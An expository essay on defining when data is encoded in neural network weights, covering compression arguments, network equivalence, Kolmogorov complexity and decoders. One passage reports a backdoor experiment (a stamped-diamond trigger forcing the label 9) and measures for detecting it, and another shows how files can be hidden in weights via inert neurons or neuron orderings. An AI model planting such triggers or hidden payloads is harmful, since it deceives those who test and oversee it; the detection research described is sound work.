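# What it means for data to be encoded in a neural network

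## The question and the ideas it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on a collection of examples. People who work with networks often say that a trained network stores, contains or encodes the data it learned from. In some loose sense this must be true, since the weights got their values from the examples, but it is harder to say exactly what it means. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on about 7 terabytes of text. The weights cannot hold all of that text word for word, yet researchers have got models of this kind to reproduce passages from their training data. Researchers usually say that the data is "encoded", but they use the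 word for several things, and even in quite simple cases one can be true without the others.

In 2022 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (trying to make AI systems do what people want), set an exercise on this question for the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, which trains new alignment researchers. Every team had to make the same informal argument precise. The argument was that a network that reproduces its training data must somehow hold the relevant information in its weights. If it holds the information compactly, it needs fewer of its weights to do so, and the rest can vary without making the network much worse. Far more settings of the weights therefore amount to a compact solution than to a wasteful one. Since training has to end at a setting that works, it will probably end at a compact one.

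Suppose a network has 100 weights and each can take ten distinguishable values. A solution that fixes 30 of the weights leaves 10^70 possible settings, while one that fixes 60 leaves 10^40. If training picked uniformly at random among the settings that work, it would land on the more compact solution, the one that fixes 30, almost every time.

Much depends on that "if". Wentworth makes the broader claim, that optimization compresses information "by default", in *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*. A commenter there objected that learning follows a path, so how easily training can reach a solution may matter more than how many settings produce it. Wentworth replied that Mingard and colleagues had found the results of training to be close to those of a random draw. *Broad Basins and Data Compression* also reports an awkward result, that training on a tiny problem mostly ended in solutions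 slightly less free than the freest available. The wider theory is also unfinished. According to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), networks reach low error by effectively compressing their data, but the link between a network's internal structure and its performance on new cases still lacks a clear mathematical account.

The argument leans on phrases that nobody had defined, and Wentworth asked for definitions of these in particular:

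- the representation of the data, or the way that representation sits in the weights;
- what it means for the representation to use some of the network's degrees of freedom and not others (he warned that single weights may be the wrong unit, since a representation might occupy directions that mix many weights);
- what it means for two settings of the weights to use the same representation or, more loosely, to do the same thing internally.

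He also set three requirements for a good answer. It had to be testable, meaning that one could look for the defined thing directly in a trained network, using approximations if necessary. It had to generalize to systems quite unlike present networks, and he suggested imagining biological ones. And it had to support a mathematical proof that training probably finds the more compressed representations.

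Garrett Baker's team chose sameness because they thought it was the most likely route to formalizing the whole argument, and because they expected most other teams to go straight to measuring how much the weights can vary. They compared the internal states of small networks trained on two toy tasks, but were unsure what to conclude from the results. Baker later stood by the choice, but wrote that if the team had gone another way, he would have wanted to work out "what it means for data to be encoded in a network".

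### Weights, activations and loss

Suppose a very small network takes two numbers, a and b, computes h = max(0, w₁a + w₂b), and returns w₃h. Training has set the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to 1, −1 and 2. For the input (3, 1), the network computes h = 2 and returns 4. For the input (1, 3), it computes h = 0 and returns 0. The weights are the same in both runs, but h depends on the input. A value like h, which the network computes on the way to its answer, is called an activation. Data can therefore be in the weights, which persist between runs, or in the activations, which last for only one run.

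The loss measures how badly the network does on its training examples, for instance as the average squared gap between its outputs and the correct ones. If the only example maps (3, 1) to 4, the weights above have a loss of 0. If w₃ is raised to 2.5, the network returns 5 and the loss is 1. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss. *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, the write-up of another sprint in the same programme, describes this as a landscape. Each horizontal position is a setting of the weights, and the height shows how good that setting is, with lower being better. Training starts at a random spot and rolls downhill until it settles. Wentworth called his argument "broad peaks induce data compression"; his broad peaks are what others call broad basins, with the landscape drawn upside down.

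Many settings of the weights can have the same lowest loss. With that single example, any weights for which 3w₁ + w₂ is positive and w₃(3w₁ + w₂) = 4 have zero loss. This is one equation in three unknowns, so the zero-loss settings form a two-dimensional surface. For a linear network with N weights, k independent examples leave N − k directions free, as Rohin Shah points out in a comment on Hebbar's *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022). All the settings that fit the training data equally well make up the solution set, sometimes called the Rashomon set.

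Networks in the solution set can compute different functions. The weights (0, 2, 2) also get the training example right, but for the input (1, 3) they give 12, where the original weights (1, −1, 2) give 0. The weights (2, −2, 1) are functionally equivalent to the original, meaning they give the same output on every input, because doubling the first two weights cancels out halving the third.

### Counting information in bits

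Saying how much data a network holds takes a unit, and information theory supplies the bit. There are two main ways of counting bits, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, set side by side. Claude Shannon's, from 1948, starts from a random source. The entropy of the source is the uncertainty about its next outcome:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x and p(x) is the probability of each. For N equally likely outcomes this comes to log₂ N. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Grünwald and Vitányi mention the teletype, whose 32 characters need log₂ 32 = 5 binary digits each. Shannon proved that uncertainty and message length go together in general: the best code for a source uses, on average, at least H(X) binary digits per outcome and at most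 H(X) + 1.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one random quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. For example, the roll of a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of uncertainty. Learning whether the result is odd or even leaves three equally likely possibilities, or about 1.58 bits, so it provides 1 bit of information about the roll.

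An obvious way to define encoding is to let X be the training data and Y the trained weights. Morris and colleagues start with this definition but abandon it as a practical measure, because entropy is a property of a source, and in practice there is only one dataset and one network. Nobody can estimate from a single pair how probable other datasets would have been given those weights. Even with more samples, entropy would not measure the complexity of an individual message. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source that can emit only two messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, even if each message is an extremely complex string.

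The other way of counting applies to individual objects. It uses a fixed decoder, a procedure that turns strings of bits into objects. The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest string that the decoder turns into it. When the decoder is a general-purpose programming language, the description length is the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A million-bit string that repeats 01 has a tiny K. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K close to a million, because there are far too few short programs for every possible record to have one. Some objects look patternless but have a small K. For example, a program of a few characters prints 1267650600228229401496703205376, because the number is 2^100.

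The version that matters for networks is K(x|w), the length, not counting w, of the shortest program that prints x when given w as input. *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019) retraces Kolmogorov's reasoning about it. Access to w cannot make the shortest program longer, since a program can ignore w, so it is fair to call the difference K(x) − K(x|w) the amount of information in w about x. Let x be the million coin flips. If w is a file that contains them, K(x|w) is only the few bits needed for a program that copies w, and the difference is nearly a million bits. If w is a record of some other million flips, the difference is about zero. This definition uses no probabilities, so it applies to a single dataset and a single network, which is why Morris and colleagues use it.

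The two ways of counting agree well where both apply. If a source is simple to describe, the average K of its outputs is about equal to its entropy.

Kolmogorov complexity has serious drawbacks as a measure. It depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts K by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, but that shift can be larger than the complexity being measured when x is only a few dozen bits long. The more serious drawback is that no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That program would then be a description of the string much shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. So K satisfies Wentworth's requirement of provability well but does poorly on testability. An ordinary compression program gives upper bounds on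 K(x) and K(x|w), but the difference between those bounds can be too high or too low as an estimate of the true difference.

### Two tasks, 32 bits and 2.3 bits

The two toy tasks from Baker's team are good test cases for any definition of encoding because we can count by hand what there is to encode. Each task takes a string of five bits and returns a single bit, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible inputs.

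In the lookup task, someone flips a coin once for each string, writes down the results, and trains a network to return them. There are 2^32 possible tables, about 4.3 billion, all equally likely, so specifying one takes 32 bits. The strings require no extra bits, since sender and receiver can agree to list them in numerical order.

In the first-bit task, the network returns the first bit of the string, so that 10110 gives 1 and 01110 gives 0. The number of bits here depends on what the receiver already knows. Someone who regards all 4.3 billion tables as equally likely needs 32 bits for this one too. Someone who knows that the rule copies one of the five positions, and regards each position as equally likely, has only to learn which. That takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. (A single message would need three whole binary digits; 2.3 is the entropy.)

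The two tasks also differ in how much an example reveals about the other answers. If we assume the rule copies one position, the single example "10000 gives 1" shows that it copies the first bit, because copying any other position would have given 0. In the lookup task, a person who has seen 31 of the 32 labels still knows nothing about the last one.

Baker's team expected a network trained on the lookup task to store all of the data, or at least to implement something equivalent to a table, and a network trained on the first-bit task to store little of it. It is not obvious how to check this. File size doesn't distinguish the networks, because 100 weights at 16 bits each take up 1,600 bits on disk whichever task the network has learned. Running them doesn't distinguish them either, because a perfectly trained network of either kind returns a complete and correct table when given all 32 strings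 in turn. One could therefore say that the first-bit network contains 32 labels, but one could also say that it contains 2.3 bits, because someone who already knew the kind of rule would have only that much left to learn from it.

Sameness relates one network to another, while encoding relates a network to data. If two networks have learned the same lookup table, whether they do the same thing internally depends on both networks, and one could ask the same question about two untrained networks. Whether one of them encodes the table depends only on that network and the table. One can also ask whether a network encodes data it wasn't trained on. If the new data is a table of 32 new coin flips, the network's outputs will match about 16 of the results by luck, but its weights carry no information about the new table, so it encodes zero bits of it.

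## When two networks do the same thing

Before Baker's team could define sameness, they had to choose among at least four things that "two networks do the same thing" might mean:

- *Equal outputs on the training set.* The networks give the same answers on the examples they trained on, as all the zero-loss members of a solution set do.
- *Functional equivalence.* They give the same output on every possible input.
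- *Equal weights up to symmetry.* One could turn one set of weights into the other using only changes, such as reordering the neurons, that never affect the output.
- *The same algorithm inside.* They reach their answers by the same method, whatever their weights are.

Networks whose weights are the same up to symmetry are always functionally equivalent, and functionally equivalent networks always agree on the training set. Neither converse holds in general. Sharing an algorithm doesn't fit into this ordering, because two networks might implement the same algorithm with quite different weights, or use it to compute different functions, as when one program sorts a list in ascending order and another in descending order.

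### Equal outputs

The lookup task and the first-bit task have only 32 possible inputs, and the training set contains all of them. Two networks that have learned the same task perfectly are therefore functionally equivalent on strings of bits, though they may give different outputs for an input like 0.5. Most training sets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so if two networks give the same outputs on the training examples, we can't infer much about whether they do so on other inputs.

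In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Glukhov (2026) argues that this is a problem for anyone who treats a trained model as an identifiable object. Tests can show that two models differ, but no finite number of tests can show that they are equivalent, since they may differ on the next input. He worries, among other things, that a modified model could pass every test and then misbehave on one particular input. He concludes that people who call two models "the same" should say which kind of sameness they mean.

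His argument applies to someone who can only run the models. Someone with access to the weights can sometimes do better. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, z) for some weighted sum z, like h in the earlier example. According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), an efficient algorithm can decide whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) compute the same function. With two or more hidden layers, the weights still determine the answer, but the problem is coNP-complete, or as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. No method can solve it efficiently for every pair of networks unless P = NP.

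Checking whether two networks compute the same function is much easier if they multiply weighted sums together instead of applying max(0, z). Their outputs are then polynomials in the inputs, and two polynomials agree everywhere exactly when their coefficients match. For example, neurons that compute (a + b)(a − b) and (a − b)(a + b) have their weights in different places, but both output a² − b². *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define *tensor similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the two networks' coefficients, weighted so that the result matches a comparison of their outputs over normally distributed inputs. It equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, so a network and a copy with doubled outputs also count as the same.

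They tested the measure on the kind of case that worries Glukhov. They trained a network to recognize digits in photographs, then continued training with a tenth of the images stamped with a small black diamond and labeled 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of stamped images, while its accuracy on clean test images was 81%. They then measured how much more alike two saved copies of the network were when both came from before this change or both from after it than when one came from each side. The gap was only 0.09 when they compared outputs on clean images. Tensor similarity, which uses no images, gave a gap of 0.24, or 0.43 for the part of the network that produces the answer 9. Comparing outputs on stamped images gave 0.62, but that requires knowing about the stamp. The measure does not work for ordinary ReLU networks or for most leading models, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues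 doubt that any measure for those networks is independent of data, unaffected by symmetries and practical to compute.

### Equal weights up to symmetry

The two best-known symmetries are easy to check by hand. The table shows a network with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, followed by two altered versions of that network. The last column gives the output for the input (3, 1).

| Network | h₁ | h₂ | Output | For (3, 1) |
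|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | max(0, a − b) | max(0, a + b) | 2h₁ + 3h₂ | 2·2 + 3·4 = 16 |
| Neurons swapped | max(0, a + b) | max(0, a − b) | 3h₁ + 2h₂ | 3·4 + 2·2 = 16 |
| First neuron rescaled | max(0, 10a − 10b) | max(0, a + b) | 0.2h₁ + 3h₂ | 0.2·20 + 3·4 = 16 |

The swap works because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, so ten neurons give 3,628,800 versions of the same network. The rescaling works because max(0, 10z) = 10·max(0, z), and the same is true for any other positive factor. A negative factor would change the network because it would switch the neuron on where it used to be off.

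How far do these symmetries explain functional equivalence? It depends on the kind of neuron. For networks that use the smooth function tanh in place of max(0, z), they nearly settle it: *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, reports that under known conditions two such networks with the same function have the same architecture and the same weights up to swaps and sign flips. (A sign flip negates all the weights into and out of a neuron, which changes nothing because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).)

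Two ReLU networks can compute the same function without being related by swapping or rescaling neurons. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) gives a small example. One network computes max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) with two hidden layers, and another computes max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) with one. Both return 0 when x is below 0, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. Swapping and rescaling can't turn one network into the other because neither operation changes the number of layers. Zhang and Bölcskei also prove that the axioms of a many-valued logic, in which statements can be partly true, generate all such equivalences between ReLU networks on inputs from 0 to 1, apart from some degenerate networks.

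Even with the architecture fixed, whether the function determines the weights can depend on the weights themselves. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a region of weight space where the function determines the weights up to swaps and rescalings. They also construct a region where the weights can vary in other ways without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the network could compute it. They count the independent ways a function can vary as the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. If the network in the table also had an adjustable constant in each hidden neuron and in the output, it would have nine parameters, and its function could vary in seven independent ways. The other two directions are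 the rescalings of the two hidden neurons. This matters for Wentworth's argument because a count of free directions in a ReLU network will include one rescaling for each hidden neuron, and these rescalings have nothing to do with the data.

### The 2022 experiment

Baker's team wanted a definition of sameness that required more than matching outputs but allowed for differences in detail. They started from methods for solving a Rubik's cube. Two people seem to be using the same method if one makes a quarter turn clockwise wherever the other makes three quarter turns anticlockwise, or if one solves the white face first and the yellow face last, as is usual, and the other does the reverse. The team suggested that two processes do the same thing in the same way if knowing one makes it easy to predict the operations of the other. Reordering a network's neurons should preserve the method because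 it is a simple change, but training a new network to copy the old one's outputs might not, because that change is complicated.

They first hoped to measure the mutual information between two whole networks, but this needs a probability distribution, which they estimated would require several billion networks trained on several trillion tasks. They then considered matching intermediate states. This works for the quarter turns, since the cube is in the same state after three turns one way as after one turn the other way. It fails for the two face orders, where the cube is never in the same state except at the start and the end, and no particularly simple rule translates one set of states into the other. They used a version of state matching anyway, partly because they suspected an earlier mistake in their reasoning.

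The version they tried compares layers. Let x be the activations of one layer and y those of another, treated as random quantities because the input is random. The *information ratio* is

IR(x, y) = MI(x, y) / H(x, y),

where MI is mutual information and H(x, y) = H(x) + H(y) − MI(x, y) is the entropy of the pair. The ratio is 1 when each layer's activations determine the other's, and 0 when they are independent. To compare a network X with m layers to a network Y with n layers, the team averaged the ratio over all pairs of layers:

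Sim(X, Y) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ IR(xᵢ, yⱼ).

They expected a higher score between networks trained on the lookup task than between networks trained on the first-bit task, because they thought there were many ways to copy a bit but only one way to memorize a random table. To compute entropies, they counted two activations as equal if their entries differed by at most 0.00001 on average. They report training 20 networks on each task. This matches the caption for the information shared between corresponding layers of different networks, but other captions list 200 networks per task for the information that layers share with the input, and 30 networks compared with one reference network for the similarity scores.

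The results were hard to interpret. The first-bit networks seemed able to discard more of the input than the lookup networks did. As the team had predicted, the lookup networks perhaps shared slightly more information with one another in their final layers, but their graphs were messier, which the team thought might be evidence against the theory. Overall, the team took the results as evidence against the theory, but as stronger evidence that they were not good at designing experiments. One member later called the similarity measure arbitrary and pointed out that the team had picked its numerical thresholds more or less at random, although these could matter a great deal.

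The score itself also had a flaw, which they noticed. A network can be more similar to another network than to itself. Suppose a network X for the first-bit task has three hidden layers. The first two give different activations for all 32 strings, and the third keeps only the first bit. Two layers that both keep all five bits have a ratio of 1. A layer that keeps five bits and a layer that keeps one share 1 bit out of 5, so their ratio is 0.2. The score of X with itself is then (4·1 + 4·0.2 + 1)/9, or about 0.64. Now let Y be a network that keeps all five bits in every hidden layer and picks out the first bit only at the output. The score of X with Y is (6·1 + 3·0.2)/9, or about 0.73, so X is more similar to Y than to itself by this measure.

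Y's layers would give the same ratios if Y had learned a random table, because the score depends only on which inputs a layer keeps apart. This is a general weakness of measuring mutual information in activations. The graphs may therefore have shown how quickly each kind of network discards information about its input, and very little about its method.

### Same function, different activations

A better measure might not have made the approach work, because networks that do the same thing don't always have similar activations, as the approach assumes. For example, suppose one network computes the hidden values (a, b) and returns their sum, while another computes (a + b, b) and returns the first value. Both return a + b for every input. In the first network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce hidden vectors with a dot product of 0. In the second, they produce (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have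 a dot product of 1. Conversely, changing the first network to return a − b would change its function without changing its hidden values.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how far this freedom goes in linear networks with two layers of weights. Such a network turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden vector to Qh but leaves the output unchanged. The paper describes the hidden layer by its *representational similarity matrix*, the table of dot products between the hidden vectors for each pair of inputs. Among solutions with the lowest possible error, this table can take almost any form. In one demonstration, the researchers chose weights so that the hidden vectors for a set of items traced the outline of an elephant. In a ReLU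 network with 1,024 hidden neurons that recognized handwritten digits, they made the activations on 1,024 images look like a picture of two elephants without changing any of the network's answers on the training set.

For this reason *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a set of online notes, advises against drawing strong conclusions from single neurons. One neuron may respond to a particular face, but there could be equivalent networks in which no single neuron does.

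Braun and colleagues show that the training data completely determines the similarity matrix for the solutions whose error rises least when random noise is added to the weights. These are the solutions that keep both the hidden activations and the output weights small. Low error on new data doesn't guarantee that the similarity matrix is determined in this way, and neither does tolerance of noise in the inputs. The proof covers only linear networks, though ReLU networks showed a similar pattern in simulations. A solution that tolerates noise in its weights is close to what Wentworth meant by a broad peak, so if training does favour broad peaks, comparing activations should work better on trained networks than the elephant example suggests.

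### The same algorithm

The Rubik's cube examples were about algorithms, and people have also tried to define when two ordinary programs use the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise definition can capture the intuitive idea. They give the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Another version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, going through 30, 12 and 6. It isn't clear whether these are one algorithm or two. A simple enough machine would divide by repeated subtraction, so both versions would carry out the same subtractions on it.

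They also describe chains of small modifications that lead from one algorithm to a quite different one, with no obvious point at which the algorithm changes. This is a problem for the idea that two algorithms are the same when a simple change turns one into the other. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C, but A and C may be more than one simple change apart even when each is one simple change from B.

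Researchers have disagreed about whether networks trained to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock, all use the same algorithm. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that such networks learned one of two algorithms. Both place each number at a point on a circle. The "Clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two points, and the "Pizza" algorithm adds the points themselves as vectors. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined networks of both kinds, including two that Zhong's team had released. They studied the neurons in groups and found that in the first layer after the attention step, where the two algorithms should differ, both kinds formed the same flat disc, the shape expected of a Pizza network. They conclude that both kinds use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for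 Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one abstract algorithm in both, but acknowledges that they differ at a lower level. Whether these networks do the same thing depends partly on how much detail one counts as part of the algorithm.

Comparing the algorithms inside two networks may not settle such cases if each network can be interpreted as running more than one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search its possible explanations systematically. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly alone. On average, each of these had about 536 consistent interpretations as a circuit of logic gates.

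They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. One checks whether either input is 1 and whether the two are not both 1. The other checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A". For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps, meaning that altering those neurons changed the output exactly as it would if the algorithm were running. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so by this standard the network runs both.

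As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network in the experiments on size had exactly one such interpretation. These are toy networks. Larger ones trained on richer data may have fewer possible interpretations, but Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks so has to show it.

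Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that explanations are not unique and try to compare networks without choosing one. An *interpretation*, for them, is a simplified algorithm that tracks a network's internal steps on some task. Its *implementations* are all the networks that it fits. Two interpretations are equivalent, to within a tolerance ε, if every implementation of either one lies within a distance ε of some implementation of the other. (More exactly, the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is less than ε.)

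Nobody can list all the implementations, so they estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity:

1. Make variants of each of the two models by altering components that play no part in the behaviour.
2. Check whether the first model's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the second model. The distance is the error left when a linear map predicts one set of activations from the other, in both directions.
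3. Do the same for the second model, and repeat the whole process n times.

Each of the n rounds has two comparisons. If s is the number of times a model was closer to its own variant than to the other model, the score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. When the other model is as close as a variant, s is about n and the score is about 1. When a model is always closer to its own variant, s = 2n and the score is 0.

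Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each program. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. They then turned to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier work had found that models in the GPT-2 family do this in one way and models in the Pythia family in another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they don't know why.

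This is much better evidence than the 2022 team had, mainly because the first test had a known answer. But the definition of equivalence still depends on how detailed the interpretation is. An interpretation that specifies every internal step exactly may have only one implementation, so almost no other network would count as equivalent. If it specifies only the inputs and outputs, every network with the right outputs on the task implements it, and equivalence just means having equal outputs. Sun and Toneva discuss both extremes and conclude that a useful definition has to fix a level of abstraction.

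### Same function with different data, and the reverse

Suppose we did have a perfect test for sameness. It still wouldn't tell us what data a network encodes, and two constructions prove it.

For the first, we add a hidden neuron to a network that has learned the first-bit task. The neuron receives the five input bits through five new weights and connects to the output through a weight of 0, so it adds 0 to the output whatever its activation, and the network's function stays the same. Braun and colleagues call this a nuisance neuron and use it to change a network's activations without changing its outputs. The five incoming weights can be anything, so we can write a file into them. A 16-bit floating-point weight can represent every whole number from 0 to 2,047, so it can store 11 bits. Three weights can therefore store a table of 32 coin flips, and about 18,200 such neurons can store a million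 flips.

Suppose we make two copies of the network and write a different file of a million coin flips into the extra neurons of each. The copies are functionally equivalent, and on any reasonable account they use the same algorithm, since the extra neurons take no part in finding the answer. But as measured by K(x) − K(x|w), the first copy has nearly a million bits of information about the first file, and the second has about zero. Some definitions of encoding exclude weights that do nothing, but whether to exclude them is a choice about what encoding means, and we can't settle it by testing whether two networks are the same.

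Two networks can hold different data even if their weights differ only by a symmetry, such as the order of the hidden neurons. Thirteen distinct hidden neurons can be ordered in 13! ways, or about 6.2 billion, which is more than the 4.3 billion possible lookup tables. Two people who agree on a numbering of the orderings could therefore send each other any of these tables by reordering the neurons.

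The second construction takes a network that has learned a lookup table, returning 0 or 1 for each string, and changes its output layer to swap the 0s and 1s. The old and new networks disagree on all 32 strings, so they are as far from functionally equivalent as two networks on this task can be. Yet either table can be recovered from the other by flipping every answer. If T is the original table and T′ is its negation, then knowing T′ leaves no uncertainty about T, so I(T; T′) = H(T) − H(T|T′) = 32 − 0 = 32 bits.

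## Why every definition needs a decoder

A network that has learned T′ seems to encode T as well, because one can run it on all 32 strings and flip every answer. Running the network and flipping its answers is a decoder, a procedure that takes weights or activations and returns data. Nobody would object to this decoder, which is short and obvious, but a definition that allows any decoder at all runs into problems.

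### A decoder for everything

Consider this argument:

1. A network's weights are a string of n bits, w, as they are on disk.
2. A network encodes a string x if some decoder returns x when given w.
3. Any procedure that a computer can carry out counts as a decoder.
4. For every string x of n bits, there is a procedure that returns x when given w.
5. So every network encodes every string of n bits.

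The fourth premise follows from simple arithmetic. The XOR of two bit strings has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so XORing with the same string twice restores the original. Let the pad p be w XOR x, where w is the weights and x is the data, and let the decoder XOR the weights with p. The decoder then returns w XOR (w XOR x), which is x.

For example, suppose the weights are the eight bits 10110010. The table gives a pad for each of three things one might want to find in them. The first two things are lists of labels for the eight three-bit strings.

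| Data wanted | x | Pad (w XOR x) | Weights XOR pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight coin flips | 01101100 | 11011110 | 01101100 |
| The first bit of each string | 00001111 | 10111101 | 00001111 |
| The letter A in ASCII code | 01000001 | 11110011 | 01000001 |

The weights are the same in every row, and they could have come from a network trained on something else entirely.

An even simpler decoder ignores the weights and prints x. Requiring the output to depend on the weights would exclude this decoder but not the pad, since flipping any bit of w flips a bit of the output. We also can't say that the pad simply contains x, because if w is a record of coin flips unrelated to x, the pad is also patternless, and someone who has only the pad learns nothing about x. The problem with the pad is that nobody could have written it without already knowing x.

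The problem also arises for activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common way of testing whether a network runs a given algorithm. The researcher translates a layer's activations into the algorithm's variables, replaces one variable with its value from a run on another input, translates back, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear translations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible translation is allowed, one can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs give different activations. They even found translations that scored perfectly on the sentences about John and Mary for language models with random weights. As training went on, though, simpler translations were enough for a perfect score. This suggests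 considering how complicated a decoder has to be, as well as whether one exists.

### Charging for the decoder

The standard reply to the triviality argument rejects the second premise and replaces "some decoder returns x" with Kolmogorov's measure of information, so that w encodes x to the extent that K(x) − K(x|w) is large. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) explains that, by this measure, the weights and the data contain the same amount of information about each other, up to a logarithmic term.

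Using the pad now gives no advantage. Let x be a million coin flips and w a million unrelated bits. A program that recovers x from w has to include the pad, which is a million patternless bits, and an instruction to XOR it with w. A program that prints x without using w has to include the million bits of x and an instruction to print them. The two programs are about equally long.

For most strings, no cleverer program does better, because there are again too few short programs. Fewer than 2^(n−20) programs are shorter than n − 20 bits, and each prints at most one string when given w. So for any fixed w, fewer than one in a million of the 2^n strings have a K(x|w) below n − 20.

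Under this definition, a working decoder also gives a lower bound on the information w has about x. If a decoder of d bits returns x from w, then K(x|w) is at most d, so w has at least K(x) − d bits of information about x. For the pad, d is about as large as K(x), so this lower bound is close to zero. For the file written into extra neurons in the previous section, a program of a few thousand bits could read the weights in order, which would show that the weights hold nearly a million bits of information about the file. Grünwald and Vitányi show more generally that running a program on a string can increase the string's information about something else by at most about the length of the program.

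One drawback of this reply is that K is uncomputable, and even proving a lower bound on it for a particular string can be impossible. To prove that w encodes a million bits of x, we would have to prove that K(x) is at least a million. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit L such that it cannot prove of any particular string that its K is above L, although nearly all strings have a K close to their length. L is often no more than a few thousand bits. In practice, we have to rely on knowing where x came from, for instance that it is a record of coin flips.

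Another problem is that K depends on the programming language. Suppose someone designs a language with the million-bit pad built in as a single command. In this language, K(x|w) is a few bits, while K(x) is still about a million, because the pad is no help without w. A translator from this language to an ordinary one would have to contain the pad, so the values of K(x|w) in the two languages can differ by about a million bits. To exclude such cases, we have to choose the language before we see the weights and the data. Even then, we can't use the measure to determine what the eight-bit weights above encode, because in most languages the instruction to XOR two strings would take more than eight bits.

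The third drawback is that K ignores computing time. A program counts as short even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run, which matters a great deal when the data is encrypted.

### An encrypted file

Suppose x is a text file of a million bits, and the shortest program that prints it has 300,000 bits. Someone feeds a random 128-bit key to a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short key into a long string that looks like coin flips. They XOR the output with the file and write the result, w, into a network's weights. This is the same operation as before, except that the pad now has a short description, the generator and the key. If the decryption program takes 10,000 bits including the key, then K(x|w) is at most 10,000, and w has at least 290,000 bits of information about the file.

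Whether anyone can get at this information depends on who is reading:

- A reader with unlimited time can try all 2^128 keys. One of them gives readable text, and the others almost certainly give noise. If the file had been a record of coin flips, every key would have given something equally plausible, and even this reader couldn't have picked out the right one. K(x|w) would still have been small, because a program that contains the right key exists whether or not anyone can identify it.
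- A reader with ordinary computers and no key could try a trillion keys a second and would need about 10^19 years to get through them all. If the generator is secure, no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing at telling its output from coin flips. For this reader, the weights are noise and encode nothing about the file. (Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, though most of cryptography assumes it.)
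- A reader with the key recovers the whole file in a moment. The key alone reveals nothing about the text, so all of the 300,000 bits come from the weights.

K(x) − K(x|w) counts the file as encoded in the weights in all three cases. Limiting the programs' running time doesn't help, because a short program that contains the key is also fast, as Finzi and colleagues point out for pseudorandom strings. Their proposed measures, including one called epiplexity, average over all possible keys, so no single program can have the right key built in.

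I don't think there is a fact about the weights alone that settles which reader is right.

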